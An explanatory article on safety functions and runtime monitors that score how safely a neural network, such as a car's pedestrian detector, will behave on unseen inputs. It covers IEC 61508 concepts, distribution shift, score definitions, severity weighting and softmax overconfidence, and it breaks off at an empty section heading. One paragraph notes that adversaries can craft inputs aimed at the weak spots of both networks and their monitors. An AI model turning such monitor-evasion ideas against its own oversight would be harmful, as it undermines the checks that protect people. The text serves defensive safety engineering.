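# Safety functions for neural networks: scoring how safely a network will behave on inputs it has not seen

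## What a safety function is

A safety function is a separate function that engineers place around a neural network after training. It estimates how safely the network will behave on a particular input and usually triggers a protective action when the estimated safety is low, such as discarding the network's output, slowing a vehicle down or handing control to a person. The term comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering behind devices like emergency shut-down systems in chemical plants. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) applied the term to neural networks in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*. Much of the same work goes by other names, such as "runtime monitor".

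### How a trained network produces an answer

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, often millions of numbers, to reduce its average error on examples with known answers. The weights then stay fixed, so the trained network is a fixed function from inputs to outputs. For a pedestrian detector in a car, the input is a camera image, represented as a long list of pixel values. The output is a set of boxes on the image, each with a score for how strongly the network classifies its contents as a pedestrian. The car brakes or continues depending on this output.

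Between the pixels and the boxes lie many layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list at one of these inner layers is an embedding of the image. O'Brien (2022), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, a doctoral thesis with the same title as the earlier paper, writes the whole network as f(x) = w(φ(x)), where φ turns the input x into an embedding and w turns the embedding into an answer. In a network that sorts inputs into k classes, the last step is usually the softmax, which converts the raw class scores z₁, …, zₖ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

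pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The largest of these numbers commonly serves as the network's confidence score. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of the field by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), describes the softmax as a mere normalisation that often yields overconfident predictions, even though the score looks like a probability.

This arrangement has no natural way to return "no answer". O'Brien gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs and receives a picture of a bird. The softmax still gives cat and dog scores that add up to 1, and if the raw scores are 4 and 0, "cat" gets 0.98. The pedestrian detector's failures can be even harder to notice, because when it misses somebody it returns no box, which is also the correct output for an empty road.

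O'Brien lists the main defences against hidden errors in ordinary safety-critical software: engineers tie each required behaviour to a specific piece of code, test every branch, and read the code for mistakes. These methods don't transfer well to a neural network, because labelled examples stand in for the specification and nobody can find a fault by reading the weights. A car can't easily do without the network, either. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a laser can measure the distance to an obstacle but cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for everything the laser detected would hardly be usable. The car therefore needs the network's output, even though that output is not fully reliable.

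### Three kinds of unseen input

Almost every image the detector processes on the road will be new to it, but there are different ways of being new.

The mildest case is a fresh sample from the training distribution. Suppose engineers trained and tested the detector in Palo Alto, and it now receives another image from the same streets in similar weather. Test accuracy is a fair guide here, but only to the detector's average performance. Ferreira and colleagues report that the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, was right on close to 91% of test images at the time of their survey, so it got roughly one in eleven wrong without any change in conditions.

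Nor do errors fall evenly. O'Brien writes the overall error as a weighted sum over contexts, where a context c might be "rain at night":

L = Σ p(c) g(c)

Here p(c) is the share of images that come from context c, and g(c) is the network's error in that context. If a context is rare, a large error in it barely changes L, so training does little to correct the error and an average over the test set does little to reveal it. A context can be defined by who is in the image as well as by the weather. O'Brien cites work by Wilson and colleagues, who found poorer detection of pedestrians with darker skin. Time of day and occlusion did not explain the gap.

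O'Brien's example of distribution shift is moving the detector to Seattle. The mix of contexts changes, so the overall error changes even if g(c) stays the same for every context. In an invented example, the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in dry weather and 20% in rain. If 5% of pedestrians in Palo Alto appear in rain, it misses 2.9% of them overall. If 40% of pedestrians in Seattle appear in rain, it misses 9.2% there with the same weights. A new city may also bring conditions that the test set never contained, and g(c) is unknown for those.

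Ferreira and colleagues divide such changes more finely, into three kinds. Covariate shift changes how an image looks but not what is in it, as fog, darkness and sensor noise do. Semantic shift occurs when a familiar kind of object has unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter coats when all the training images date from summer. Novelty occurs when an object belongs to no category the network has, such as a dog crossing the road when the network has no class for dogs.

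Distribution shift is a change in the whole stream of inputs. A single input unlike those in training is usually called out-of-distribution, or OOD. Much research tries to detect OOD inputs, on the assumption that these are the dangerous ones. Ferreira and colleagues dispute this assumption because some OOD inputs are harmless and some in-distribution inputs still produce errors. For example, the detector may work well in snow, which was absent from its training data, but miss a pedestrian in the sunny conditions it was trained on.

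Finally, somebody may have altered the input on purpose. An adversary can change a prediction by modifying a few pixels or by altering the physical scene, such as by putting stickers on a road sign or black lines on the road that a network mistakes for a lane marking. Unlike natural disturbances such as rain, these changes come from someone searching for failures, who may target the weak spots of both the detector and the safety function around it. Ferreira and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to get past general-purpose monitors.

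A more recent survey, *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025), sorts the dangers in much the same way and concludes that no single monitor deals with all of them.

### The pressure-relief valve

O'Brien explains the origin of the term using the example of a chemical plant. The process inside a vessel is inherently hazardous, and sometimes the pressure climbs too high. A relief valve then lets some of the material into another chamber, and the pressure falls back to a safe level. The valve sits outside the process and acts on one dangerous condition, without improving the chemistry or correcting whatever went wrong.

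The main standard in this area is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. In its introductory guide, IEC (2004) calls a function a safety function if a system has to perform it to keep risk at an accepted level. The standard's volume of definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), says the purpose of safety functions is "to achieve or maintain a safe state" for the equipment. A related standard, IEC 61800-5-2, adds that the function acts "in respect of a specific hazardous event" (quoted in a glossary from the manufacturer Schneider Electric). A safety function in the engineer's sense therefore guards against a specific danger that somebody has to identify beforehand.

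(Strictly, a purely mechanical relief valve falls outside IEC 61508, which covers electrical and electronic systems. The guide does allow that a safety function may use any technology.)

The guide also uses an electric motor to distinguish functional safety from other kinds of protection. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power before they overheat is functional safety, but insulation that withstands the heat is not, even though it may protect against the same hazard. Training a more robust pedestrian detector is like fitting better insulation, while a safety function is like the sensor that cuts the power. IEC gives primary importance to removing hazards through design, so on its view having a safety function does not justify using a poor network.

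IEC also describes any safety function by what it does and how likely it is to work. In the guide's example of a machine with a rotating blade, the function must cut the motor and stop the blade within one second when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm. A safety integrity level from 1 to 4 specifies how likely the function must be to work, and the blade guard needs level 2. For a function that has to act only rarely, level 2 allows between one dangerous failure in 1,000 demands and one in 100, according to the table in Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*.

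Fowler also sets out how a safety function can disappoint, in what amounts to a small piece of accounting:

actual risk reduction = maximum risk reduction − risk from loss − risk from corruption

The maximum is what the function would achieve if it never broke down, and even this generally leaves some risk. Loss means that the function does not act when it should. Corruption means that it acts wrongly or at the wrong moment, which creates a new danger. In the car, a safety function that accepts an image on which the detector then misses a pedestrian (a missed failure) leaves the original risk in place. One that brakes hard on a clear motorway (a false alarm) adds the risk of a collision from behind.

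Engineers have been suspicious of new technology in safety systems before. According to Lundteigen's course text *Functional Safety* (2026), when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many safety professionals doubted that they belonged in safety systems at all, because software was less transparent than wired relays and harder to verify. The first edition of IEC 61508, in 1998, grew out of efforts to use these controllers safely. In February 2025 IEC circulated a draft third edition of the standard's definitions, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), which adds terms for artificial intelligence.

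### How new was the idea?

O'Brien came to neural networks with this background, having done a high-school research project on pressure-relief valves, supervised by Julia Bukowski, later a co-author. The thesis work began during an internship at exida, a company with functional safety expertise. The 2019 paper sorts each outcome of a trained network into success, task failure or harmful failure. It is a task failure if the pedestrian detector misses somebody standing well back on the pavement, and a harmful failure if it misses somebody in the lane and the car hits them. O'Brien and colleagues used the harmful failures from their tests to design a safety function by hand, which cut such failures by a factor of 700 in a simulated robot task. The thesis adds a second safety function, which rejects images based on their embeddings.

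It also claims, "For the first time, we propose safety functions for NNs". This seems right about the term, and perhaps about the method of starting from observed harm and building a function against it, but the underlying idea is older.

Nine months before O'Brien's first paper, *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, March 2019) described a "supervisor" that gives each input an anomaly score and, when the input does not resemble the training data, switches the system to a "safe-track" built without machine learning. This is effectively a safety function under another name. The paper cites earlier work by Englund and Verikas on an industrial process with a neural controller, where a conventional controller took over when the error in predicting the process grew too large. It also uses the term "safety cage" for a simple threshold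 on the softmax output, following a method from Hendrycks and Gimpel. The thesis uses a softmax method of this kind as the baseline for its second safety function. Both of O'Brien's texts acknowledge a resemblance between the robot's safety function and control governors, an established technique in control engineering.

The reject option in classification is a slightly more distant relative of the safety function. It lets a classifier decline to answer instead of choosing a class. Ferreira and colleagues call it a built-in safety monitor and cite versions for neural networks and for several traditional methods, such as support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Unlike an external safety function, the reject rule is trained together with the classifier as one model. This can improve performance on a given task, but any change to the rule then requires retraining the whole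 model. A separate safety team can build an external function and add it to a network that somebody else trained.

### The score and the fallback

Nearly all of these designs have the same two halves. One half computes a safety score s(x) for the input x, with higher values meaning safer. The other half is the fallback, which is whatever the system does when the score is too low. With a threshold t, the rule is:

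- if s(x) ≥ t, use the network's output f(x);
- if s(x) < t, use the fallback.

For the pedestrian detector, s(x) might drop in heavy rain, and the car might respond by slowing down, relying on another sensor or asking the driver to take over. In O'Brien's valve, a single piece of metal handles both detection and response, which is perhaps why the distinction is easy to miss. Safety engineers distinguish error detection from recovery, but Ferreira and colleagues find that most research on monitoring machine learning deals only with detection. A paper may therefore present an excellent score without covering how the car should respond to it.

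The vocabulary does not help. Different communities have named the whole, or one half, or a particular way of building it:

| Name | What it usually covers |
|---|---|
| Safety monitor | Score and fallback, for Ferreira and colleagues, who list safety kernel, safety manager, safety bag and emergency layer as other names |
| Runtime safety monitor | Score and an alert, for Schotschneider and colleagues |
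| Supervisor | Anomaly score and a switch to a safe-track, for Henriksson and colleagues |
| Failure predictor, error prediction | Score only |
| Assessor | Score only, from a second model trained to predict how well the first will do |
| Reject option, selective classification | Both halves inside the classifier; the fallback is to give no answer |
| Safeguard, guard | A protective barrier around the network's input or output |

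A high safety score is a good sign, but a high anomaly score from a supervisor is a bad one, because the anomaly score rises as an input looks less familiar.

The fallback is easier to trust than the score. A fallback such as "brake gently to a stop" can be ordinary software, and Henriksson and colleagues want the safe-track free of machine learning so that it can pass conventional safety certification. The analogy with a relief valve is weaker for the score, because a valve responds to pressure, which is the hazard itself. No instrument measures whether a detector is about to miss somebody, so the score has to be estimated from the weather, the embedding, the network's own output, or the output of a second network. If it comes from a second network, that network can fail silently too.

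## Deciding what the function should output

Nobody can check an estimate of safety without knowing exactly what it estimates, so before engineers build a safety function, they have to decide which event counts as unsafe, what each score describes (such as a single image or a whole journey), and what kind of number the function returns. Two functions with the same information can rank the same two images differently by danger because their designers made different choices.

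### The unsafe event

A usable definition of an event lets an observer tell from what happened whether the event occurred. "The detector missed a person" meets this standard, provided someone specifies what counts as a miss, but "the detector was out of its depth" does not.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, do this for a person detector. They compare the detector's boxes with the true box around each person by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A person counts as missed if no box reaches an IoU of 0.5. The label for an image x is then:

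- z(x) = 1 (unsafe) if the detector misses at least one person in x;
- z(x) = 0 (safe) if it finds everyone.

A program can compute z(x) for any image that comes with true boxes, and Zimmermann and colleagues label about 64,000 photographs this way. The label is crude because it treats missing one person out of thirty the same as missing all thirty. It also reflects only missed people, so a box drawn around a lamp post doesn't affect it. Zimmermann and colleagues concede that the all-or-nothing label may be too coarse for some uses and suggest predicting the expected number of missed people instead.

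*Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains* (O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues, 2021) labels each pedestrian rather than each image, and separately records whether the pedestrian is in the road. It excludes anyone whose bounding box covers fewer than 300 pixels. This is practical, but it means that missing a distant person doesn't count as a failure, even on a fast road.

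All of these labels describe mistakes by the detector, and a mistake may or may not hurt anyone. O'Brien's 2019 paper instead labels the outcome of each run as a success, a task failure or a harmful failure. A run that causes harm is a harmful failure even if the network also completes its task. Every run has exactly one of these outcomes, so their probabilities add up to 1.

In the paper's simulated task, a robot had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. Without the safety function, 4.18% of runs were task failures and 5.47% were harmful failures. With it, 4.81% were task failures and 0.007% were harmful failures. If both kinds had been labeled simply "failure", the rate would have dropped from 9.65% to about 4.8%, and the results would not have shown that the safety function almost eliminated collisions.

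Harm is harder to label in driving, because collisions are rare and still photographs don't record them. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, define an event part-way between mistake and harm. On their definition, a perception error is safety-relevant only if it changes the safety decision of the car's planning software, so that the car fails to brake hard when it should or does so when it needn't. For a car following another vehicle, the first kind of error occurs when:

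perceived distance > required safe distance > real distance

If the required gap is 50 m and the real gap is 40 m, perceiving 60 m is a safety-relevant error, while perceiving 45 m is wrong but not safety-relevant. If the car doesn't detect the vehicle ahead at all, the perceived distance is infinite. Oboril and colleagues call an error severe if it can cause a collision in class S2 or S3 of the car safety standard ISO 26262. The standard's severity classes run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal).

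A definition closer to harm requires the observer to know speeds and the planner's rules as well as the true boxes, and it leaves fewer unsafe examples to learn from. Any definition based on mistakes will also miss some harm. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating deployed AI systems, separates harm that follows a failure from harm caused by intended behaviour and by misuse. For example, a car that correctly detects a pedestrian and brakes may still injure the cyclist behind it.

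### What each score describes

The simplest option is to score one input at a time. In a self-driving car, the score can then be ready before the car acts on that image. But a camera takes many images a second, and a miss in one of them may have no effect.

*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception in automated driving, gives the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. If the network repeatedly misplaces an oncoming vehicle, the car misjudges its speed and may turn into its path. The hazard comes from a sequence of errors, but the network processes one frame at a time. The paper therefore uses a "linking expression", which bounds the probability of a bad sequence in terms of the probabilities of bad frames.

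This expression depends on what causes the errors. Suppose each frame has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, which is how the paper treats errors caused by rain or snow, the chance of three in a row is 0.1%. If a smear on the lens causes all three, the chance could be close to 10%.

The function can also score a whole scenario or trajectory. In O'Brien's robot task, a scenario consists of the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the robot's goal. The network makes up to 100 decisions in a run, but the run gets only one label.

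*Progress Probes P²* (2026) evaluates a monitor on the same 600 robot runs by state and by episode. The robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitor produces a score at every time step, and a high score means that failure is likely. The state-level evaluation uses every score, while the episode-level evaluation uses only the highest score in the run. Taking the maximum is convenient, but a single brief spike can flag a run, and a spike after the robot has dropped something counts as much as one before. Episode-level results therefore also need a measure of timing. The paper reports how much of the episode had passed when the monitor first detected a failure.

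The largest unit to score is an operating domain. O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues predict the share of pedestrians a detector will find under a new mix of conditions. A company can use a number like this to help decide whether to let its cars drive in Seattle, but not to decide when a car should brake for a particular pedestrian.

Oboril and colleagues turn domain-level figures into a collision rate:

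λ = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂

Here λ₁ is the rate of perception errors that overstate the danger, and λ₂ is the rate of those that understate it. The terms p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of being in traffic where the corresponding error leads to a collision. They calculate from German motorway data that the perception error rate must stay below 10⁻⁵ for a car to average a million hours between collisions. Multiplying the terms assumes that errors and dangerous traffic are independent. This seems optimistic if fog makes both more likely, although the model allows separate figures for different speeds and types of journey.

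### Five kinds of output

Suppose the unsafe event, written Z = 1, is that the network misses a person, and the function scores one image at a time. The simplest output is a verdict, which shows only whether the score reached the threshold, s(x) ≥ t.

*Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) uses an accept-or-reject verdict and measures its coverage, the share of inputs it accepts, and its risk, the average loss on those inputs. The loss can be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, but *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) also covers continuous losses, such as the squared error of a clinical prediction. One missed failure disproves a claim that every accepted image is safe, while testing a claim about the rate of missed failures takes a batch of images. A verdict is enough for a system with only two possible responses, but it doesn't show whether an image passed easily or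 barely.

A ranking only has to put images in the right order:

if s(x₁) < s(x₂), then P(Z = 1 | x₁) ≥ P(Z = 1 | x₂)

Zimmermann and colleagues score images by the cosine similarity between two embeddings, which makes most sense as a ranking. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.84 does not mean an 84% chance of safety. A conformal p-value gives such a score a clearer meaning by comparing it with the scores of reference inputs. The ranking is wrong if failures are no more common among low-scoring images than among high-scoring ones. Rankings are useful when staff can review only a fixed number of images, such as the worst 100 each day, but they can't establish that even the best image is safe enough.

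A third option is the probability of failure:

p(x) = P(Z = 1 | x)

The estimated failure probability p(x) can only be tested on groups of images, because a single failure doesn't show that an estimate was wrong. Among 1,000 images with p(x) = 0.02, the detector should fail on about 20. If it fails on 60, the estimates are too low. Passing this test isn't enough, because a function that gives every image the overall failure rate will also pass, and its scores can't be used to tell which images are riskier.

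Showing that a failure probability is small also takes a lot of data. Srivastava calculates that 29 trials without a failure are enough to put the failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence, but 299 are needed for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. These figures apply only if the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions of use.

A probability also depends on what one knows. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, give the example of a man who thinks it's safe to reach into his mailbox because he doesn't know that someone has put a rattlesnake in it. Anyone who knows about the snake thinks it's very risky. Similarly, a function that receives only the weather might give an image a 2% chance of failure, and one that receives the embedding might give it 30%. Both can be right on average. A probability is a good choice when all failures are about equally bad, or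 when another part of the system supplies how bad each failure is.

Expected harm includes the costs. ISO/IEC Guide 51 takes a similar view of risk, as Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, point out: it combines the severity of a harm with its probability. Srivastava splits the probability in two, which for a single image gives:

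h(x) = P(F | x) × P(H | F, x) × E[S | H, F, x]

F is a failure, H is harm caused by that failure, and S is the severity of the harm. Brakes and additional sensors can lower the middle factor by stopping a failure from hurting anyone. To test h(x), an observer compares it with the average harm over many similar images. This can take a long time because a few rare disasters may dominate the average.

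Expected harm is the right choice when failures differ widely in their consequences and the fallback has a cost too. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, work out the resulting rule for language models that can either answer a question or refuse. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs L, and refusing a question that has an answer costs C. If p is the chance of being correct, answering is worthwhile when p − (1 − p)L ≥ −C, which rearranges to:

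p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

With C = 2, the model needs a 50% chance of being right if the penalty for an error is 5, and a 97% chance if the penalty is 100.

Expected harm under the network needs to be compared with expected harm under the fallback, not with zero, because switching to the fallback may not help. *RESCUE* (2026) tested robot monitors as triggers for an intervention and found no evidence that using any type of monitor was better than never intervening when the robot's own policy was strong.

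The last kind of output is a distance to the nearest unsafe case:

d(x) = the smallest ‖x − x′‖ over all unsafe inputs x′

A stated distance to the nearest unsafe case is wrong if any unsafe case is closer. A certified safe radius is a guaranteed lower bound on this distance. The distance can also be measured on the network's output y. In *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) define a safety level s(y) = aᵀy + b, which is zero at the edge of the safe region and negative beyond it. They consider the lowest level the network can produce and the level it reaches with at least a chosen probability. A single output below the claimed lowest level disproves that claim, but it takes many low outputs to disprove the probabilistic one.

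Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, apply the idea to a trajectory. In their example, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps:

ρ = the minimum over those steps of min(12 − |angle|, 2.4 − |position|)

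If the pole tilts by at most 9 degrees and the cart moves at most 2.0 units away, the margins are 3 and 0.4, and ρ is the smaller of them, 0.4. A positive ρ means the behavior is safe, but its size depends on the units. If the position were measured in tenths of a unit, the margins would be 3 and 4, and the pole rather than the cart would determine ρ.

Lin and colleagues also varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings the trajectories differed greatly from those in training, but ρ stayed high, so distance was a better guide to safety than similarity to training. Distance works well for limits that engineers can write down, such as speeds and gaps, but nobody can write down the set of all images in which a detector misses someone. Distance also doesn't measure the probability of a collision, since a car parked 20 cm from a wall is very unlikely to hit it.

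### When the outputs disagree

Suppose a car takes image A on a fast road and image B while crawling through a car park. The detector has a 2% chance of failing on A, with an average harm of 100 if it does. It has a 20% chance of failing on B, with an average harm of 1. (The numbers and the units of harm are invented.)

| Output | Image A | Image B | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 2% | 20% | B |
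| Expected harm | 2 | 0.2 | A |
| Verdict, rejecting above a 5% chance of failure | accept | reject | B |
| Verdict, rejecting above an expected harm of 1 | reject | accept | A |

With 1,000 images of each kind, the detector would fail about 20 times on the A images, for a total harm of 2,000, and about 200 times on the B images, for a total harm of 200. A safety function that ranks the images by probability of failure and can stop half of them would stop all the B images, which would prevent 91% of the failures but only 9% of the harm.

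Expected harm gets this case right, but it also gives a score of 2 to both A and an image C with a one in 50,000 chance of a harm of 100,000. Kaplan and Garrick call the definition of risk as "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason. They define risk as the whole list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence, and plot it as a curve of how likely the damage is to exceed each level. A car that has to decide whether to brake needs something simpler than a curve. Srivastava compromises by reporting expected loss together with the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible, so that a low expected loss isn't taken to mean that the loss in that scenario would be survivable.

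The evidence on how much severity weighting matters in practice is mixed. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) ranks 32 voice systems twice, once by accuracy and once by severity-weighted risk. The rank correlation between the two is only 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026), weights that varied with the robot's situation cut the penalty score for missed failures from 313 to 82, but mostly because the predictor became more cautious. At equal false-alarm rates, the advantage nearly disappeared. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), on answering questions about medical images, finds that steeper weights barely change the ranking of the scoring methods. On one dataset, however, they roughly halve the share of questions the system can answer at a fixed error rate. These are different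 experiments, so any joint conclusion is tentative, but severity seems to matter more for comparing whole systems and deciding how often to let one act than for choosing between scoring methods.

### Who sets the severities

Image A has a higher expected harm than B only if a failure on A is more than ten times as bad as a failure on B, so whoever sets this ratio decides which image is more dangerous. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* gives life safety a weight of 10 and minor service problems a weight of 1. With those weights, A and B both have an expected harm of 0.2. The steepest weights in *Adapt or Calibrate?* are 1, 3 and 9, which would make B slightly worse. Neither set of weights was meant for pedestrians, but ratios this small can easily understate how much worse a death is than an inconvenience.

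In both papers the authors made the final decisions, although a language model drafted the medical tiers. In the car industry, safety analysts use ISO 26262 to rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability (how easily a driver could prevent the harm). *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies this method to perception networks. For example, it rates a failure to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions as potentially fatal. These ratings apply to types of hazard, so a safety function would still have to identify which hazard a given image presents.

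Lei and colleagues give language models four questions at a time and ask them to pick the ones where a failure would have the greatest and the least consequences. A statistical model turns these choices into a score for how serious a failure would be on each of 15,000 questions. On a sample of 1,500, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with that of 25 human annotators. This is decent agreement about which errors are worse, but the example of A and B depends on how many times worse one error is than another, and the correlation is not evidence about that.

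Severity classes have the same limitation. If A is in class S3 and B in class S1, multiplying their probabilities by 3 and 1 gives 0.06 for A and 0.2 for B, which is the wrong order again. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes a similar reversal with two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. The second gets the higher risk rating because each spill is more severe, but the first loses more than 52 pounds a week. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that such ratings can be worse than random when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as with A and B.

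Putting all harms on one scale has drawbacks even when the ratios between them are accurate. Enough avoided delays will outweigh a death, and a harm that falls mainly on one group, such as pedestrians with darker skin, may hardly affect the total. Kaplan and Garrick allow damage to have several dimensions, such as loss of life and loss of property. Srivastava refuses to convert non-monetary harms into prices and add them to financial losses. Some outcomes are prohibited whatever the benefit.

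I think it's reasonable to refuse to add such harms together, but refusing doesn't remove the trade-off. If a car brakes for a one in 1,000 chance of hitting someone but not for a one in 10,000 chance, its designers have in effect decided that a collision is as bad as somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 needless stops. Writing the ratio down at least lets other people dispute it. A designer can also give each kind of harm its own score and limit, so that a high risk of injury triggers the fallback no matter how much delay that causes, but somebody still has to choose the limits.

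## How a safety score differs from a confidence score

Every softmax classifier already returns a confidence score between 0 and 1, which resembles a safety score and takes almost no extra computation. Treating 1 minus the confidence as the probability of failure, without building a separate safety function, works better than one might expect, but only under conditions that many safety-critical systems don't meet.

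### How a network computes its confidence

Suppose a network in a car sorts objects on the road into plastic bags, traffic cones and pedestrians, and it gives one image raw scores of 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores add up to 23.80, which gives the following softmax values:

| Class | Raw score | exp(score) | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| Traffic cone | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
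| Pedestrian | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

The prediction is "plastic bag", with a confidence of 0.844. Adding 10 to all three raw scores would not change the confidence, because it depends only on the gaps between them. Doubling the scores would raise it to 0.980. Confidence therefore measures how far the leading class is ahead of the others, not how much the object resembles a plastic bag.

A confidence score is good at showing when two classes are nearly tied. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde, 2025) shows a handwritten 6 that a network classified correctly, but with a softmax value of only 0.495, against 0.491 for a 5. Even a threshold of 0.5 would have sent this digit to a person.

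A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. The usual measure of miscalibration sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share nᵦ/n of the images:

calibration error = Σ (nᵦ / n) |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found calibration errors of only 0.008 to 0.017 for four networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. A miscalibrated network can be overconfident or underconfident. One network whose last layer they had barely trained was right 79% of the time, but its average confidence was about 25%.

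Temperature scaling can often improve calibration by dividing every raw score by a constant T, which engineers choose using labelled images kept out of training. In the example, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.844 to 0.629. The predicted class stays the same, and the ranking of images by confidence hardly changes.

The AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is here the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that ranks at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Across 48 runs, Kalita and Singh measured an AUROC of 0.876 both before and after temperature scaling. Calibration therefore matters when someone reads the score as a probability, but a function that only accepts or rejects images mostly needs a good ranking and a suitable threshold.

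### High confidence far from the training data

One might expect confidence to fall as inputs become stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a very common kind of network it eventually rises towards 1 instead. A ReLU network is built from units that compute max(0, t), which means that each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. The proof has four steps:

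1. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. There are finitely many patterns, so the space of inputs divides into finitely many flat-sided regions with one formula in each.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so the path can't leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the path eventually stays in one of them for good.
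3. In that region, the raw score of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are constants. The class with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of every other class, by a gap that grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax depends only on these gaps, so the confidence approaches 1.

If vₖ · x is 3, 1 and 0 for the three classes and every aₖ is zero, the confidence is 0.844 at α = 1, 0.980 at α = 2 and 0.99995 at α = 5. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same constants vₖ within a region. Hein and colleagues consider such a match hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent the rise in confidence, because dividing the gaps by a fixed T only slows their growth. The result doesn't apply to radial basis function networks, an older design whose probabilities become nearly equal far from the training data.

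The theorem doesn't directly cover photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so α can't grow forever. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed random noise. When they adjusted the noise to raise the confidence, the average reached 1.000. They also scaled up noise images until the confidence reached 99.9%, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. Confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of these images.

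The network is less confident on average about house numbers than about familiar images, so confidence is of some use in detecting unfamiliar inputs. But a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepts 78% of the house numbers, none of which the network can classify correctly.

Retraining can partly correct this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues trained a second network to be unsure about noise, which cut average confidence on the adjusted noise to 0.112 without reducing accuracy. But average confidence was still 0.764 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look similar to the training images but show other categories. A car is also much less likely to encounter random noise than an unusual vehicle.

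### Calibration depends on the mix of inputs

Confidence can also mislead when none of the inputs are unusual. In an invented example, a network gives a confidence of 0.9 to a group of images, eight in nine of which were taken in dry weather. It is right on 95% of the dry images and 50% of the rainy ones, or 90% overall, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But 0.9 is too low for the dry images and too high for the rainy ones. If rain becomes more common and half of the images are rainy, accuracy falls to 72.5% while the confidence stays at 0.9.

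Kalita and Singh measured the gap between confidence and accuracy for 14 CIFAR-10 networks on 19 standard kinds of image corruption. Overconfidence was worst under the noise corruptions, where average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38. Corruption had less effect on how well confidence ranked correct predictions above errors. Over all the corruptions, confidence had an AUROC of 0.835 for detecting errors, compared with 0.920 on clean images.

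A change in how common each class is can also hurt a network's performance. In a set of retinal scans that Kalita and Singh used, 8% of the training images showed drusen (deposits under the retina), but a quarter of the test images did. Their networks recognised only 14% of the drusen scans, on average. Adjusting the outputs for the new mix of classes raised this to 53%. This adjustment requires knowing or estimating the new mix, which the confidence score does not provide.

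Temperature scaling on the original test data can't correct for conditions that appear later. The engineers can correct for them by recalibrating on labelled images from the new conditions, but they need those images before they can trust the score.

### Attackers and costly mistakes

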